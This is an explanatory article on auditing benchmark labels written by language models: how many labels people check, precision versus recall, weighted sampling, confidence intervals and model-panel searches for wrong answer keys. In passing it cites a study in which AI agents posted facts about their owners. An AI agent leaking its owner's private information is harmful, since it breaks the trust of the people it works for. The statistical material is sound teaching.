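# Human audits of LLM-labelled benchmarks: how many labels to check, and when to relabel

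## How a benchmark gets its labels from a model and its checks from people

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. Each item usually has a label, the answer that counts as correct, and a system's score is the share of items on which its output matches the label. People used to write nearly all of these labels. Many designers now have a large language model (LLM) write them and have people check only a sample. The LLM and its prompt together are the *labeller*, and a person who checks some of its labels is an *auditor*.

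People sometimes check only a tiny fraction of the labels a model produces. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations. It used language models to extract 13.6 million separate claims, link the claims to the provisions they addressed, and judge whether the links held. People then checked at most 50 labels from each of eleven steps and found 95% of them correct.

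### Why designers use models to label

The obvious reason to use a model for labelling is cost. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of human and model labels on one task, detecting hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. A human label cost $0.083 and a GPT-5.2 label about $0.001. At the human rate, labelling the 13.6 million claims in *DOCKET* once would cost more than $1.1 million.

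The cost gap between model and human labels depends a good deal on the model. For sentiment labelling, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost per example of at most $0.0025 for a self-hosted model and about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial one. Crowdworkers in the same study cost £0.41 per example, which covered three people's judgements.

In specialist fields, the shortage of experts probably matters more than the price. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that "GPU hours are elastic; physician hours are not." A medical label may require a physician to read a patient's chart and exercise judgement, so datasets that physicians label in full tend to be small.

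### Why a wrong label costs more in a test than in training

Models also learn from labelled examples, and a modest share of bad labels there often does little harm, because a pattern that holds across thousands of examples outweighs scattered mistakes. A wrong label matters more in a test item, because a correct output is then marked as an error and no later step corrects it.

*A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (Randall and Heisenberg, 2026) describes a flood-prediction model that was trained and tested on the same faulty maps, which left out floodwater hidden under cloud. The model still learned to predict flooding in those places correctly, but only 52% of the area it marked as flooded was also marked as flooded on the maps.

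Randall and Heisenberg also cite a result by Lam and Stork that is easy to reproduce. If a classifier truly gets 6% of a 10,000-item yes-or-no test wrong, it makes 600 errors and gives 9,400 correct answers. If 1% of the test's labels are wrong at random, about 94 of the correct answers count as errors and about 6 of the errors count as correct. The recorded total is then 688 errors, roughly 15% too high. The effect is larger for better models. For a classifier that truly gets 1% of items wrong, the same label error rate nearly doubles the recorded error rate.

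Published benchmarks can contain many faulty labels. Ye and colleagues re-examined MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical score calculations whose labels partly came from GPT-4, and estimated that at least 27% of the test labels were wrong or impossible to compute from the patient's notes. Scoring against the original labels understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. These figures are estimates because they rely largely on labels that another model recomputed. Physicians worked through 50 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the recomputed label in 37 and with the original in 10.

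Human-written answers can be wrong too. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. After the review, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Wrong reference answers explain only some of that rise, because part of it came from better grading and from dropping flawed questions, which cut the number of questions from 202 to 116.

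The contrast between testing and training has limits. Systematic label errors can harm training too, because they do not average out as scattered ones do. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of one small model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for matching the label. The copy trained on recomputed labels scored 13.5 points higher on the physicians' cases. And a test with some bad labels may still rank models correctly. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten well-known test sets, yet correcting them did not change the order of the models.

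Some researchers therefore use a model to label the training data and people to label the test data. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) studies whether a model's internal states predict the success of its reasoning. For the first model studied, GPT-4o mini labelled the training data and people labelled the test set. Human and model labels agreed on 91% to 95% of test items, depending on the dataset. For the second model, GPT-4o mini labelled both sets, and the paper advises caution with those results. Hakimi and colleagues also kept human labels for testing. When a model labels a benchmark's test set, the audit has to make up for the lack of human labels.

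### The procedure, from definition to verdict

Suppose a team wants to measure how well AI systems detect false claims in conversation. It has 10,000 transcripts of people talking with a chatbot and needs to know which ones contain a false claim. Such errors are fairly common. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports incorrect or inconsistent content in 31.4% of the question-and-answer pairs in its benchmark, which all come from real chats.

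The team starts by writing a definition of the label. It should say, for example, whether a statement counts as false if it was true last year, or if the user made the claim and the chatbot merely went along with it. Human annotators settle such cases among themselves during training, often without writing down the answers. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) gives an example from political science, a set of rules for classifying how politicians claim credit for summit outcomes. The original trained coders reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Independent coders who had only the published rules reached about 0.43. A language model also has only the written rules, and it cannot ask a colleague about unclear cases.

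The next step is to write the prompt, which contains the definition, the context of the task and the form the answer should take. Small decisions about the prompt change many labels. Hakimi and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 twice over the same 25,974 comments. With one overall question, the model flagged 7,847 as hostile. With two narrower questions (does the comment concern immigrants or immigration policy, and does it portray these groups negatively?), it flagged 5,651. "Labeller" therefore has to mean the model together with its prompt, so a new prompt makes a new labeller even if the model stays the same.

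It is sensible to test the prompt before using it to label every item. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends testing it on a small set of items with careful human labels, keeping those items out of the prompt's examples, and setting the required level of agreement in advance. This trial helps the team choose a labeller, and the later audit checks the labels that the chosen labeller produced.

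The labeller then works through all 10,000 transcripts. It labels 2,000 positive, meaning that they contain a false claim, and 8,000 negative.

The team then draws a random 5% of the labels in each group. That share is the *audit fraction*. The number of labels it yields is the *audit sample size*, here 100 positives and 400 negatives, or 500 in all. The sample has to be random. Software that flags suspicious labels is good at finding errors, but Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that a sample picked that way can give a biased estimate of how many errors there are.

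The auditors read the 500 transcripts and apply the same written definition, ideally without seeing what the labeller decided. Where they disagree, they discuss the case or bring in another person. The label on which they settle is the *reference label*, and the team counts errors against it as though it were the truth. The audit comes out like this:

| Labeller's verdict | Transcripts | Audited | Found wrong |
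|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (contains a false claim) | 2,000 | 100 | 8 |
| Negative (contains no false claim) | 8,000 | 400 | 12 |

In the 8 wrong positives the auditors found no false claim after all. The 12 wrong negatives each contain one that the labeller missed.

The team compares the audit result with its *relabelling threshold*, the percentage of correct labels below which it labels the batch again. Some teams state this threshold as a maximum error rate, so 90% correct becomes a limit of 10% errors. The team should choose the threshold before it sees the audit result.

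The team can accept the labels, correct only the errors that the auditors found, or revise the definition or the prompt, relabel the whole batch and draw a new sample. Correcting only the errors found fixes 20 labels and leaves 9,500 transcripts that nobody has looked at. Repeating the third option until a batch passes is a *relabelling loop*.

In *TamilEOT*, Santhoshkumar (2026) followed most of these steps to label thousands of pauses in Tamil phone calls by whether the speaker had finished. The first labels came from a simple rule rather than a language model. The rule marked a turn as complete if the other person took over, and as incomplete if the pause fell inside one segment of the transcript. One listener judged 197 clips without seeing the labels, and agreed with 95.9% of the audited "complete" labels but only 44.4% of the audited "incomplete" labels from pauses inside a segment.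 The rule had in effect tracked whether the speaker went on talking rather than whether the utterance was finished.

Santhoshkumar then tested seven audio-capable models on the same 197 clips, and six met the 90% pass mark. The chosen model agreed with the listener 97.5% of the time and relabelled the whole pool for $5.69, reversing 53% of the old "incomplete" labels. The 97.5% is probably slightly high, because Santhoshkumar used the same clips to choose the model and to score it, but no plausible correction would justify keeping the original labels.

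### Four decisions that designers often run together

"We manually checked 10% of the labels" describes only one of the four decisions in quality control, and a designer can get that one right and still get the others wrong.

The first decision is how many labels to check. Checking 5% means 500 checks for 10,000 transcripts but only 50 for 1,000, and 50 checks give a much less precise estimate of the error rate. For *IncompeBench* (2026), a music-search benchmark labelled by Gemini 3 Pro, annotators reviewed 385 pairs of queries and songs, a number that comes from a formula for a chosen margin of error. Klie and colleagues find that most projects don't justify their sample size. Some teams check every record instead of a sample. For *ATBench* (2026), people checked all 1,000 records of AI agents' behaviour. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on just 5 records but revised 165 of the finer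 labels, such as the type of harm, so a small audit of the verdicts alone would have made the finer labels seem more accurate than they were.

A team doesn't have to check the same fraction of labels in every group. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a model to flag posts in which AI agents disclosed facts about their owners. Annotators checked 600 flagged posts and confirmed 463. They also checked 361 unflagged posts and found 6 disclosures, which gave an indication of how much the model missed. A team can also have people check only the items on which the model seems unsure, but this requires different guarantees.

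Two audits with the same error limit can reach different verdicts on a batch, depending on how they apply the limit. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), where people supply the labels, inspectors check 20% of each batch and fail it if more than 10% of the checked labels are wrong. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Farronato, Avogaro and colleagues, 2026) also used a 10% limit, for an outside firm's markings of damage on photographs of bridges and other structures, but applied it separately to false alarms and missed defects. Separate limits matter when one group is small, because errors in that group have little effect on the overall rate. If the auditors of the chat transcripts had found 30 wrong positives and no wrong negatives, the error rate across all 500 would have been 6%, and a single 10% limit would still have passed the batch.

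An audit's pass rate doesn't settle whether the labels are good enough unless the minimum acceptable rate is also stated. Experts who spot-checked a random 10% of the products in *IndustryBench-MIPU* (2026), a test of reading product attributes from images, reported a pass rate of 96.7%. That sounds high and may well be good enough, but readers can't tell from the rate alone how low it would have had to be for the labels to be redone.

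Practice varies most in the last decision, which is what to do after a failure. Under the *MultiWorldBench* rule, the whole batch goes to a different annotator. Farronato and colleagues returned failed batches to the firm for correction, and in batches that passed they fixed only the errors they had noticed. The reviewers of *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a set of questions about information-rich images, revised the prompts and regenerated the affected items instead of editing the images by hand. When errors cluster, it is possible to review only the kind of label affected. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), an audit found that 19 of a model's 51 positive diagnoses were wrong, and 15 of the 19 relied on symptoms alone. An annotator therefore reviewed all 186 reference labels of that kind and changed 118 to negative.

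The right response depends on why the labels were wrong. Tai and Li separate several causes: the model may have misapplied a clear rule, the written definition may have left the case open, or the reference label itself may be wrong. For each pattern of error, they have a reviewer read five to ten affected documents, and they rewrite the definition only if most of those documents show the same repairable flaw. A team that skips this reading and adjusts the prompt until the model's labels match the auditors' can copy the auditors' mistakes into thousands of labels that had been right.

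## What precision measures and what it leaves out

The chat transcript auditors found errors in 8 of 100 positive labels and 12 of 400 negative labels. If the unchecked labels have the same error rates, about 160 of the 2,000 positive labels (8%) and about 240 of the 8,000 negative labels (3%) are wrong. These estimates have a margin of error, but treating them as exact makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

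| | Contains a false claim | Contains none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive | 1,840 | 160 | 2,000 |
| Labelled negative | 240 | 7,760 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,080 | 7,920 | 10,000 |

### Four measures of the same labels

An audit report may quote any of four numbers for these labels, and they can differ a good deal.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (positive label) | Correct positives ÷ all items labelled positive | 1,840 ÷ 2,000 = 92% |
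| Recall (positive label) | Correct positives ÷ all items that contain a false claim | 1,840 ÷ 2,080 = 88% |
| Label error rate | Wrong labels ÷ all labels | 400 ÷ 10,000 = 4% |
| Raw agreement | Checked items on which labeller and auditors agree ÷ all checked items | 480 ÷ 500 = 96% |

Precision and recall are calculated separately for each label, so "97% precision" means little unless the report names the label. Here, the negative label has a precision of 97% and a recall of 98%.

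In this example, raw agreement (96%) is 100% minus the label error rate (4%), because the team treats the auditors' verdicts as correct and checked 5% of each group. If the team had checked a larger share of the positives, raw agreement in the sample would no longer match the figure for the whole dataset. Raw agreement also doesn't assume that either side is right, so researchers can use it to compare two auditors.

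The label error rate counts every mistake equally, regardless of which label was mistaken for which, so it can hide large differences in their effects. Lin, Krever and colleagues (*Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, 2026) studied wildlife records from Kenya of the kind that determine conservation payments. A record that mistakes cattle for a lion adds a rare species and can raise the payment, whereas confusing two common, similar species may change very little. The biodiversity score was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 with the expert-corrected ones. Lin and colleagues therefore keep the full table of submitted against verified labels instead of a single rate.

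### What an audit of the positives can't show

The team spent 400 of its 500 checks on negatives and found only 12 errors, but it needed those checks to estimate recall. Checking only the positives would have given the same 92% precision whatever the negatives contained. Recall would be 100% if none of the negatives were wrong, but about 70% if 10% were wrong, because the labeller would then have missed 800 false claims.

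A perfect system would score only 96% on the finished benchmark, because it would lose marks on the 240 misses as well as the 160 wrong positives.

The problem gets worse when the label is rare. Suppose the labeller had marked only 200 transcripts positive and 9,800 negative, with the same error rates in each group. Then 184 of the positives would be correct, and 294 of the negatives (3%) would contain a false claim. Recall would fall from 88% to 38%, even though precision stayed at 92% and the label error rate improved from 4% to 3.1%.

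Raw agreement would improve too, from 96% to 96.9%. Cohen's kappa, an agreement score that corrects for chance, would instead fall from 0.88 for the original transcripts to 0.53 for the rare-label version. Its formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is what two labellers would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. When most items are negative, two labellers agree on most of them by chance. From the drop in kappa, the team could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the errors were false alarms or misses.

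Precision can also be low because violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of its positives are false. In 10,000 items, there would be 10 real violations and about 10 false alarms. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping recall above a set level. An audit of the positives would quickly reveal the false alarms, but detecting low recall requires someone to read the negatives too.

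Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, checked for both wrong and missing labels. Agent skills are packages of instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular task, and developers often modify published ones. A Claude model labelled 1,220 sets of these modifications and could give each set several labels from a list of 46 patterns, such as adding a step to a procedure. Two auditors then reviewed a random sample of 293 sets. They removed 30 labels that the evidence didn't support and added 136 that the model had left out. Label precision was 95.9%, but recall was only 83.9%. If the auditors had only marked the model's labels as right or wrong, they would have missed the 136 omissions.

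Wu and colleagues call their precision an upper bound, because the auditors worked from the model's own labels. Recall may also be too high, since auditors who start from a list can overlook what it omits. The auditors added more than four labels for every one they removed, so the model's total label count was too low. Wu and colleagues describe its counts of the patterns as slight overestimates, which may be true of the main patterns, and say that the missing labels were mainly secondary ones.

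Some software checks only the labels that are present. *LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) is a package that uses language models to record what fictional characters do and which traits their behaviour suggests. Its review step shows the user 100 random annotations by default. In an example based on *The Simpsons Movie*, the reviewer rated 95% of them correct. Rosenbusch states that these ratings do not cover omissions, and recommends looking for them by manual review or by comparing different settings.

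A second example in the same paper suggests how many annotations a model could miss. The model produced 1,981 annotations when it read *Pride and Prejudice* in short chunks, but 578 when it read whole chapters. Rosenbusch scored 50 annotations from each version and found little difference in accuracy. Some of the extra annotations may be repeats or finer divisions of the same behaviour, but a user who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to suspect that one version had less than a third as many annotations as the other.

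### Estimating an error rate and hunting for errors

Random checking is a slow way to find misses. The auditors of the transcripts had to read about 33 negatives for each false claim that the labeller had missed, and with a better labeller they would have to read more. Looking first where errors seem likely should be faster, but a sample picked that way can give the biased estimate that Klie and colleagues warn about.

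Wu and colleagues audited a random sample of records and also every record with a label that the Claude model had marked as low-confidence. There were 38 such labels in 35 records, and 25 of those records were outside the random sample. The auditors removed 31 of the 38 labels (82%), compared with about 4% of the labels in the random sample. Wu and colleagues left the 25 extra records out of their estimates of precision and recall. Including them would have made the model look less precise than it was.

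Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, searched a larger set of 48,662 questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They had ten models answer the questions and flagged 1,140 where at least half of the models with a readable answer agreed on one that differed from the benchmark's. GPT-5.4, which could search authoritative security sources, checked 998 of the flagged questions and judged the benchmark's answer wrong in 238 (23.8%). One of these answers gave the total length of a packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data as 60 bytes. In another 653 cases, GPT-5.4 judged the benchmark right and the models wrong. Two people reviewed 50 of its verdicts and upheld 46.

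Berriche and colleagues warn against reading 23.8% as the benchmarks' error rate, which would imply about 11,600 wrong answers. The 238 confirmed errors are 0.5% of all the questions, but the true share could be well above that because nobody checked the 47,522 unflagged questions.

One of the eight benchmarks, CyberMetric, received no flags, but it may still contain wrong answers. The search misses an error when the models make the same mistake as the benchmark or split their votes among several other answers.

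A sample can also mix random and targeted checks. bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026), in *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, used one language model to extract experiments from chemistry papers and another to judge the extracted records. To test the judge, they compared it with a simpler automatic grader. People read every record the two disagreed on, but only a random sample of those they agreed on. This is an efficient way to find out which grader is better, because only the records they disagree on can show a difference. The judge matched the human verdict on 85.7% of the reviewed records. That figure may not hold for all the records, because people were more likely to review disputed ones.

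### Weighting each checked label

A team can check suspicious items more often than others and still get an unbiased estimate, provided that it knows each item's chance of selection and weights each checked item by the inverse of that chance.

Suppose the team checks 200 transcripts from each group instead of 5% of both, and finds errors at the same rates as before. That gives 16 wrong positives and 6 wrong negatives. The error rate in the sample is 22 out of 400, or 5.5%, which is too high because positives make up half the sample but only a fifth of the dataset. Each positive had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so each wrong one stands for 10. Each negative had a 1 in 40 chance, so each wrong one stands for 40:

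(16 × 10) + (6 × 40) = 160 + 240 = 400 errors

Dividing by 10,000 gives the 4% error rate the original audit found. With the same weights, the 184 correct positives stand for 1,840 and the 6 misses for 240, so recall is again 1,840 ÷ 2,080, or 88%.

For groups like these, weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the dataset gives the same answer: (0.2 × 92%) + (0.8 × 97%) = 96%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses this formula with groups based on a model's stated confidence. The estimate is sound even if that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because the method only requires a random sample within each group.

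The general version, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, lets each item have its own chance of selection. To estimate the number of errors, the team adds up 1 ÷ (chance of selection) for every checked item found to be wrong. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) applies this estimator to audits of AI labels and shows that, as long as every item has some chance of selection, it is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true value over many repeated audits.

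The cybersecurity search does not meet that condition, because the questions without a flag had no chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for their absence. Berriche and colleagues would have needed to check at least a small random sample of them.

Pinterest's system meets the condition. Each day it draws a sample that favours content with many views and a high risk score, and weights each item by the inverse of its chance of being drawn. A small minimum sampling weight ensures that content without a score can still be drawn. The risk score only affects which items the language model labels and is never used as a label, so a bad score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

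However, very uneven weights can let a single error greatly change the result. If an item had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection and turns out to be wrong, it counts as 1,000 errors. Dobi and colleagues therefore track the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted checks that would be as informative. It equals (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights), which is about 294 for the 400 checks in the example.

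Targeting can save many checks when the team chooses the chances well. Lin and colleagues' method updates the chances after every check, favouring groups that are large and whose labels are hard to predict. On 33,403 wildlife records, it typically needed 603 checks to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee. Targeting accounts for only part of the saving, because the new method also predicts the correct labels and uses each check to correct its predictions. Poor predictions increase the number of checks needed but don't bias the estimated error rate.

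### Searching with the answers of many models

Berriche and colleagues flagged questions by a simple vote. Two other searches check whether stronger models do better on an item than weaker ones, as they usually do when the item is sound. If the benchmark's answer is wrong, stronger models are more likely to find the true answer and be marked incorrect, while weaker ones may match the wrong answer by luck. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists both searches among the methods for deciding which items to review first.

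Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, measure how strongly success on each question correlates with success on the others. If a benchmark tests a single ability, these correlations should be positive, so experts first check the questions with the lowest ones. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. The highest share with a real flaw in any one benchmark was 84% (42 of 50).

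In this study, a flaw can be a wrong label, an ambiguous question or a fault in the automatic grading. For one flagged question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". About 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were invalid. Grading faults accounted for 93% of those, and only about one question had a wrong answer key, so relabelling the flagged questions would leave most of the flaws in place.

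The correlations also rest on the assumption that a benchmark tests a single ability. If it tests several, a sound question that relies on an unusual one can look suspicious. Truong and colleagues tested several signals on GSM8K, and none found all the questions that earlier reviewers had marked as invalid. They recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, because similar models add little information.

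Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, apply a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers together with the properties of each question. For a model with ability θ, the probability of matching the benchmark's answer is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty of the question is b, and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The floor, c, allows for guessing. The ceiling, d, is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model would match the benchmark's answer, and it should be close to 1 if that answer is right. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They flag the question if the second curve fits better, which means that stronger models match the benchmark's answer less often.

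They flagged 874 of nearly 21,000 questions in seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. One flagged question asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The benchmark's answer is 150, and the correct answer, 240, is not among the options. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong label, leaving aside questions with no single best answer. Across all 874, 81% had either a wrong label or no single best answer.

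These percentages come from GPT-5.4's judgement of the labels, since nobody could review all the questions by hand. GPT-5.4 is a strong model and may tend to agree with the strong models whose answers led to the flags, so the 95% could be somewhat too high. Land and Bikel read all the questions above a stricter cut-off, except those from one expert-written benchmark. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many real errors but sometimes endorsed the benchmark's answer when neither answer was clearly better.

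The search's own recall is much lower than 95%. GPT-5.4 also judged 3% of the unflagged questions to be wrong or subjective. There were more than 18,000 unflagged questions, so that is roughly 550 bad ones, compared with about 710 among the flagged questions. By this rough count, the search found a little over half of the bad questions. A designer who corrected every flagged error would still leave hundreds of bad questions in the benchmark.

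A designer also shouldn't reverse a label just because the search flagged it. Six of the flagged questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers Land and Bikel assumed to be correct. Weaker models seemed to guess on these questions, while stronger ones settled on the same tempting wrong answer. A wrong label would produce the same pattern, so someone who knows the subject has to read the question.

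Both searches need answers from many models, which a team may not have before it releases a benchmark. When Land and Bikel reduced their panel from 114 models to 57, the share of real errors among the 100 most suspicious questions fell only from 98% to 97%, but it was 85% with 15 models and 71% with 7. A simpler ranking, by how often the ten strongest models rejected the benchmark's answer, did nearly as well in the full panel, where 91.5% of its top 200 questions were real errors. That ranking may be enough for a team that only wants to know which questions to read first.

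When a language model labels a benchmark, the models under test may resemble it and repeat its mistakes, so their agreement with a wrong label raises no suspicion. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 questions on which all the text-generating models gave the same answer, because such questions can't separate strong models from weak ones. In 27 of these, every model had rejected the benchmark's answer, and when Land and Bikel read those 27, they found that most of the benchmark's answers were wrong. In most of the others, every model had agreed with the benchmark. Analysing the models' responses can't reveal any wrong answers among these. People can find them only by reading a random sample of the items that nobody suspects.

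## How many labels must be checked

The chat transcript auditors found 8 errors in 100 positive labels, and the calculations so far have treated 8% as the true error rate. Even if the true rate is 8%, only about 15% of random samples of 100 would contain exactly 8 errors, and another sample could easily have contained 5 or 12. The accuracy of such an estimate depends mainly on how many labels people check, and much less on what percentage of the dataset they check.

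### Why the count matters more than the percentage

The precision of an audit depends much more on the number of labels checked than on the percentage. Suppose two teams each check a random 10% of their labels and find that 8% of those are wrong. One team has 500 items, so it checked 50 labels and found 4 errors. Its true error rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 19%. The other has 50,000 items, so it checked 5,000 labels and found 400 errors. Its true error rate is probably between 7.3% and 8.8%.

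If the larger team had checked only 50 labels, or 0.1%, it would have been about as uncertain as the smaller team. Sampling error shrinks as the number of checks grows, at nearly the same rate in a small dataset as in a large one.

Auditing a fixed percentage of each batch therefore gives rougher estimates of the error rate for smaller batches. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) divided 34,248 prompts and conversations that people had labelled for safety into batches of 1,000 to 3,000. They audited 10% to 15% of each batch, or 100 to 450 items. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points with 100 checks and 2 points with 450.

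The percentage does matter once it is large, and two probability models show how. The simpler one, the binomial model, treats each check as an independent draw with the same chance p of finding an error. The probability of finding k errors in n checks is then

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This would be exactly right if auditors returned each transcript to the pile and might draw it again. In practice they check each one only once, which is what the hypergeometric model describes. If K of the N labels in the dataset are wrong,

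P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) ÷ C(N, n)

Under this model, uncertainty shrinks as fewer labels remain unchecked, and it disappears when the auditors have checked them all. The margin of error is approximately the binomial margin multiplied by √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1)), where N is the total number of labels and n is the number checked. For 100 checks out of 2,000 labels, that factor is 0.97, so the two models give nearly the same margin.

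Klie and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the binomial model is good enough when people check less than a tenth of the labels. Above that, it tends to overestimate how many checks are needed. *Peerify* (2026), a test of whether models can verify claims made in peer reviews, has human labels for 300 claims, or 37.5% of the benchmark. If those 300 were drawn at random, the margin of error would be about a fifth narrower than for 300 checks of a very large dataset.

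### A range for 92 correct out of 100

A confidence interval turns an audit result into a range of plausible true values. Clopper and Pearson's exact method, published in 1934, sets each end of the range by calculating how unlikely the result would be if the true value were there. The team found 8 errors in 100 positive labels. If the true error rate were 15.2%, a sample of 100 would contain 8 or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, so 15.2% is the upper end. If the true rate were 3.5%, a sample would contain 8 or more errors only 2.5% of the time, so 3.5% is the lower end.

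The 95% interval for precision runs from about 85% to 96%, so about 70 to 300 of the 2,000 positive labels may be wrong. The "95%" means that if the team repeated the audit many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true precision.

For the negatives, 12 errors in 400 checked labels give an interval of about 1.6% to 5.2% for the error rate, or 125 to 415 missed false claims. Recall could then be anywhere from about 82% to 94%, even if the number of correct positives were known exactly.

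Many textbooks teach an easier formula, the normal or Wald interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 92 out of 100 this gives 86.7% to 97.3%, and both ends are slightly too high. The formula gets worse as the share of correct labels approaches 100%, which is the range designers aim for. If all 50 checked labels are correct, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean the unchecked labels were certain to be correct too. Small audits can easily produce this result, since 20 checks find no errors 36% of the time when 5% of labels are wrong.

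Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulating many small tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. This figure is an average over true accuracies from 0% to 100%, and the intervals do worse near the extremes. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, ran similar simulations for text labelling. For highly accurate labellers and samples under 50, the intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less.

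Statisticians disagree mildly about what to use instead. Klie and colleagues recommend the exact interval because it is conservative. Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval, which is roughly equivalent to adding four imaginary checks, two with the label right and two with it wrong. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for right-or-wrong data, after comparing several methods on small samples. Anglin finds both intervals acceptable.

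The choice between the Wilson and exact intervals makes little practical difference. In Berriche and colleagues' audit, human reviewers upheld 46 of 50 verdicts by GPT-5.4, or 92%. The reported Wilson interval is 81.2% to 96.8%, and the exact interval would be 80.8% to 97.8%. With either interval, the share of all verdicts that reviewers would uphold might be as low as about 81%.

### What an audit with no errors allows

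An audit that finds no errors still leaves room for some. If the true error rate is p, the chance that a random label is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The highest plausible error rate is the one at which a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a random sample of labels contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 5.8% for 50 checks, 3.0% for 100 and 1.0% for 300. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives approximately the same result. The bound is one-sided because the lower limit is zero when an audit finds no errors.

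| Labels checked | Highest plausible error rate if none are wrong | 95% interval for the error rate if 8% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 2.2% to 19.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.5% to 15.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 4.6% to 12.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5.8% to 10.7% |

The bound is most useful when an audit covers several kinds of label with a few checks each. In one check of the *DOCKET* labels, Spangher and colleagues drew ten items from each of eleven labelling steps. The annotator could decide 102 of them and upheld the model's label on 97, an error rate of about 5% with an interval of roughly 2% to 11%. With only five errors, at least six of the eleven steps had none, but ten checks with no errors are compatible with a true error rate of 26%. The audit therefore supports a claim about the pipeline as a whole but provides very little evidence about any single step.

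*MIRROR* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own abilities, had one person audit 420 items from six experiments. The auditor disagreed with the automatic label on 42 items, but the paper counts only one of those as a genuine labelling error. Most of the rest arose because software had misread a model's response. The auditor checked only 25 items from each of two experiments and found no genuine errors, so the true error rate in either could still be as high as 11%.

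### Where the figure of 385 comes from

Many audits check 385 items, or a number close to it. The figure comes from solving the normal formula for n. If e is the margin of error the team will accept,

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

The team doesn't know p before the audit, so it assumes the worst case, p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest. With a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.8416 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025 = 384.16, which rounds up to 385 labels.

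The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so the same sample size can appear in audits of very different datasets, including *IncompeBench*. A small dataset needs somewhat fewer checks. The usual correction reduces the sample from n to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) ÷ N), where N is the size of the dataset. Wu and colleagues applied it to their 1,220 records of modified agent skills and got a sample of 293.

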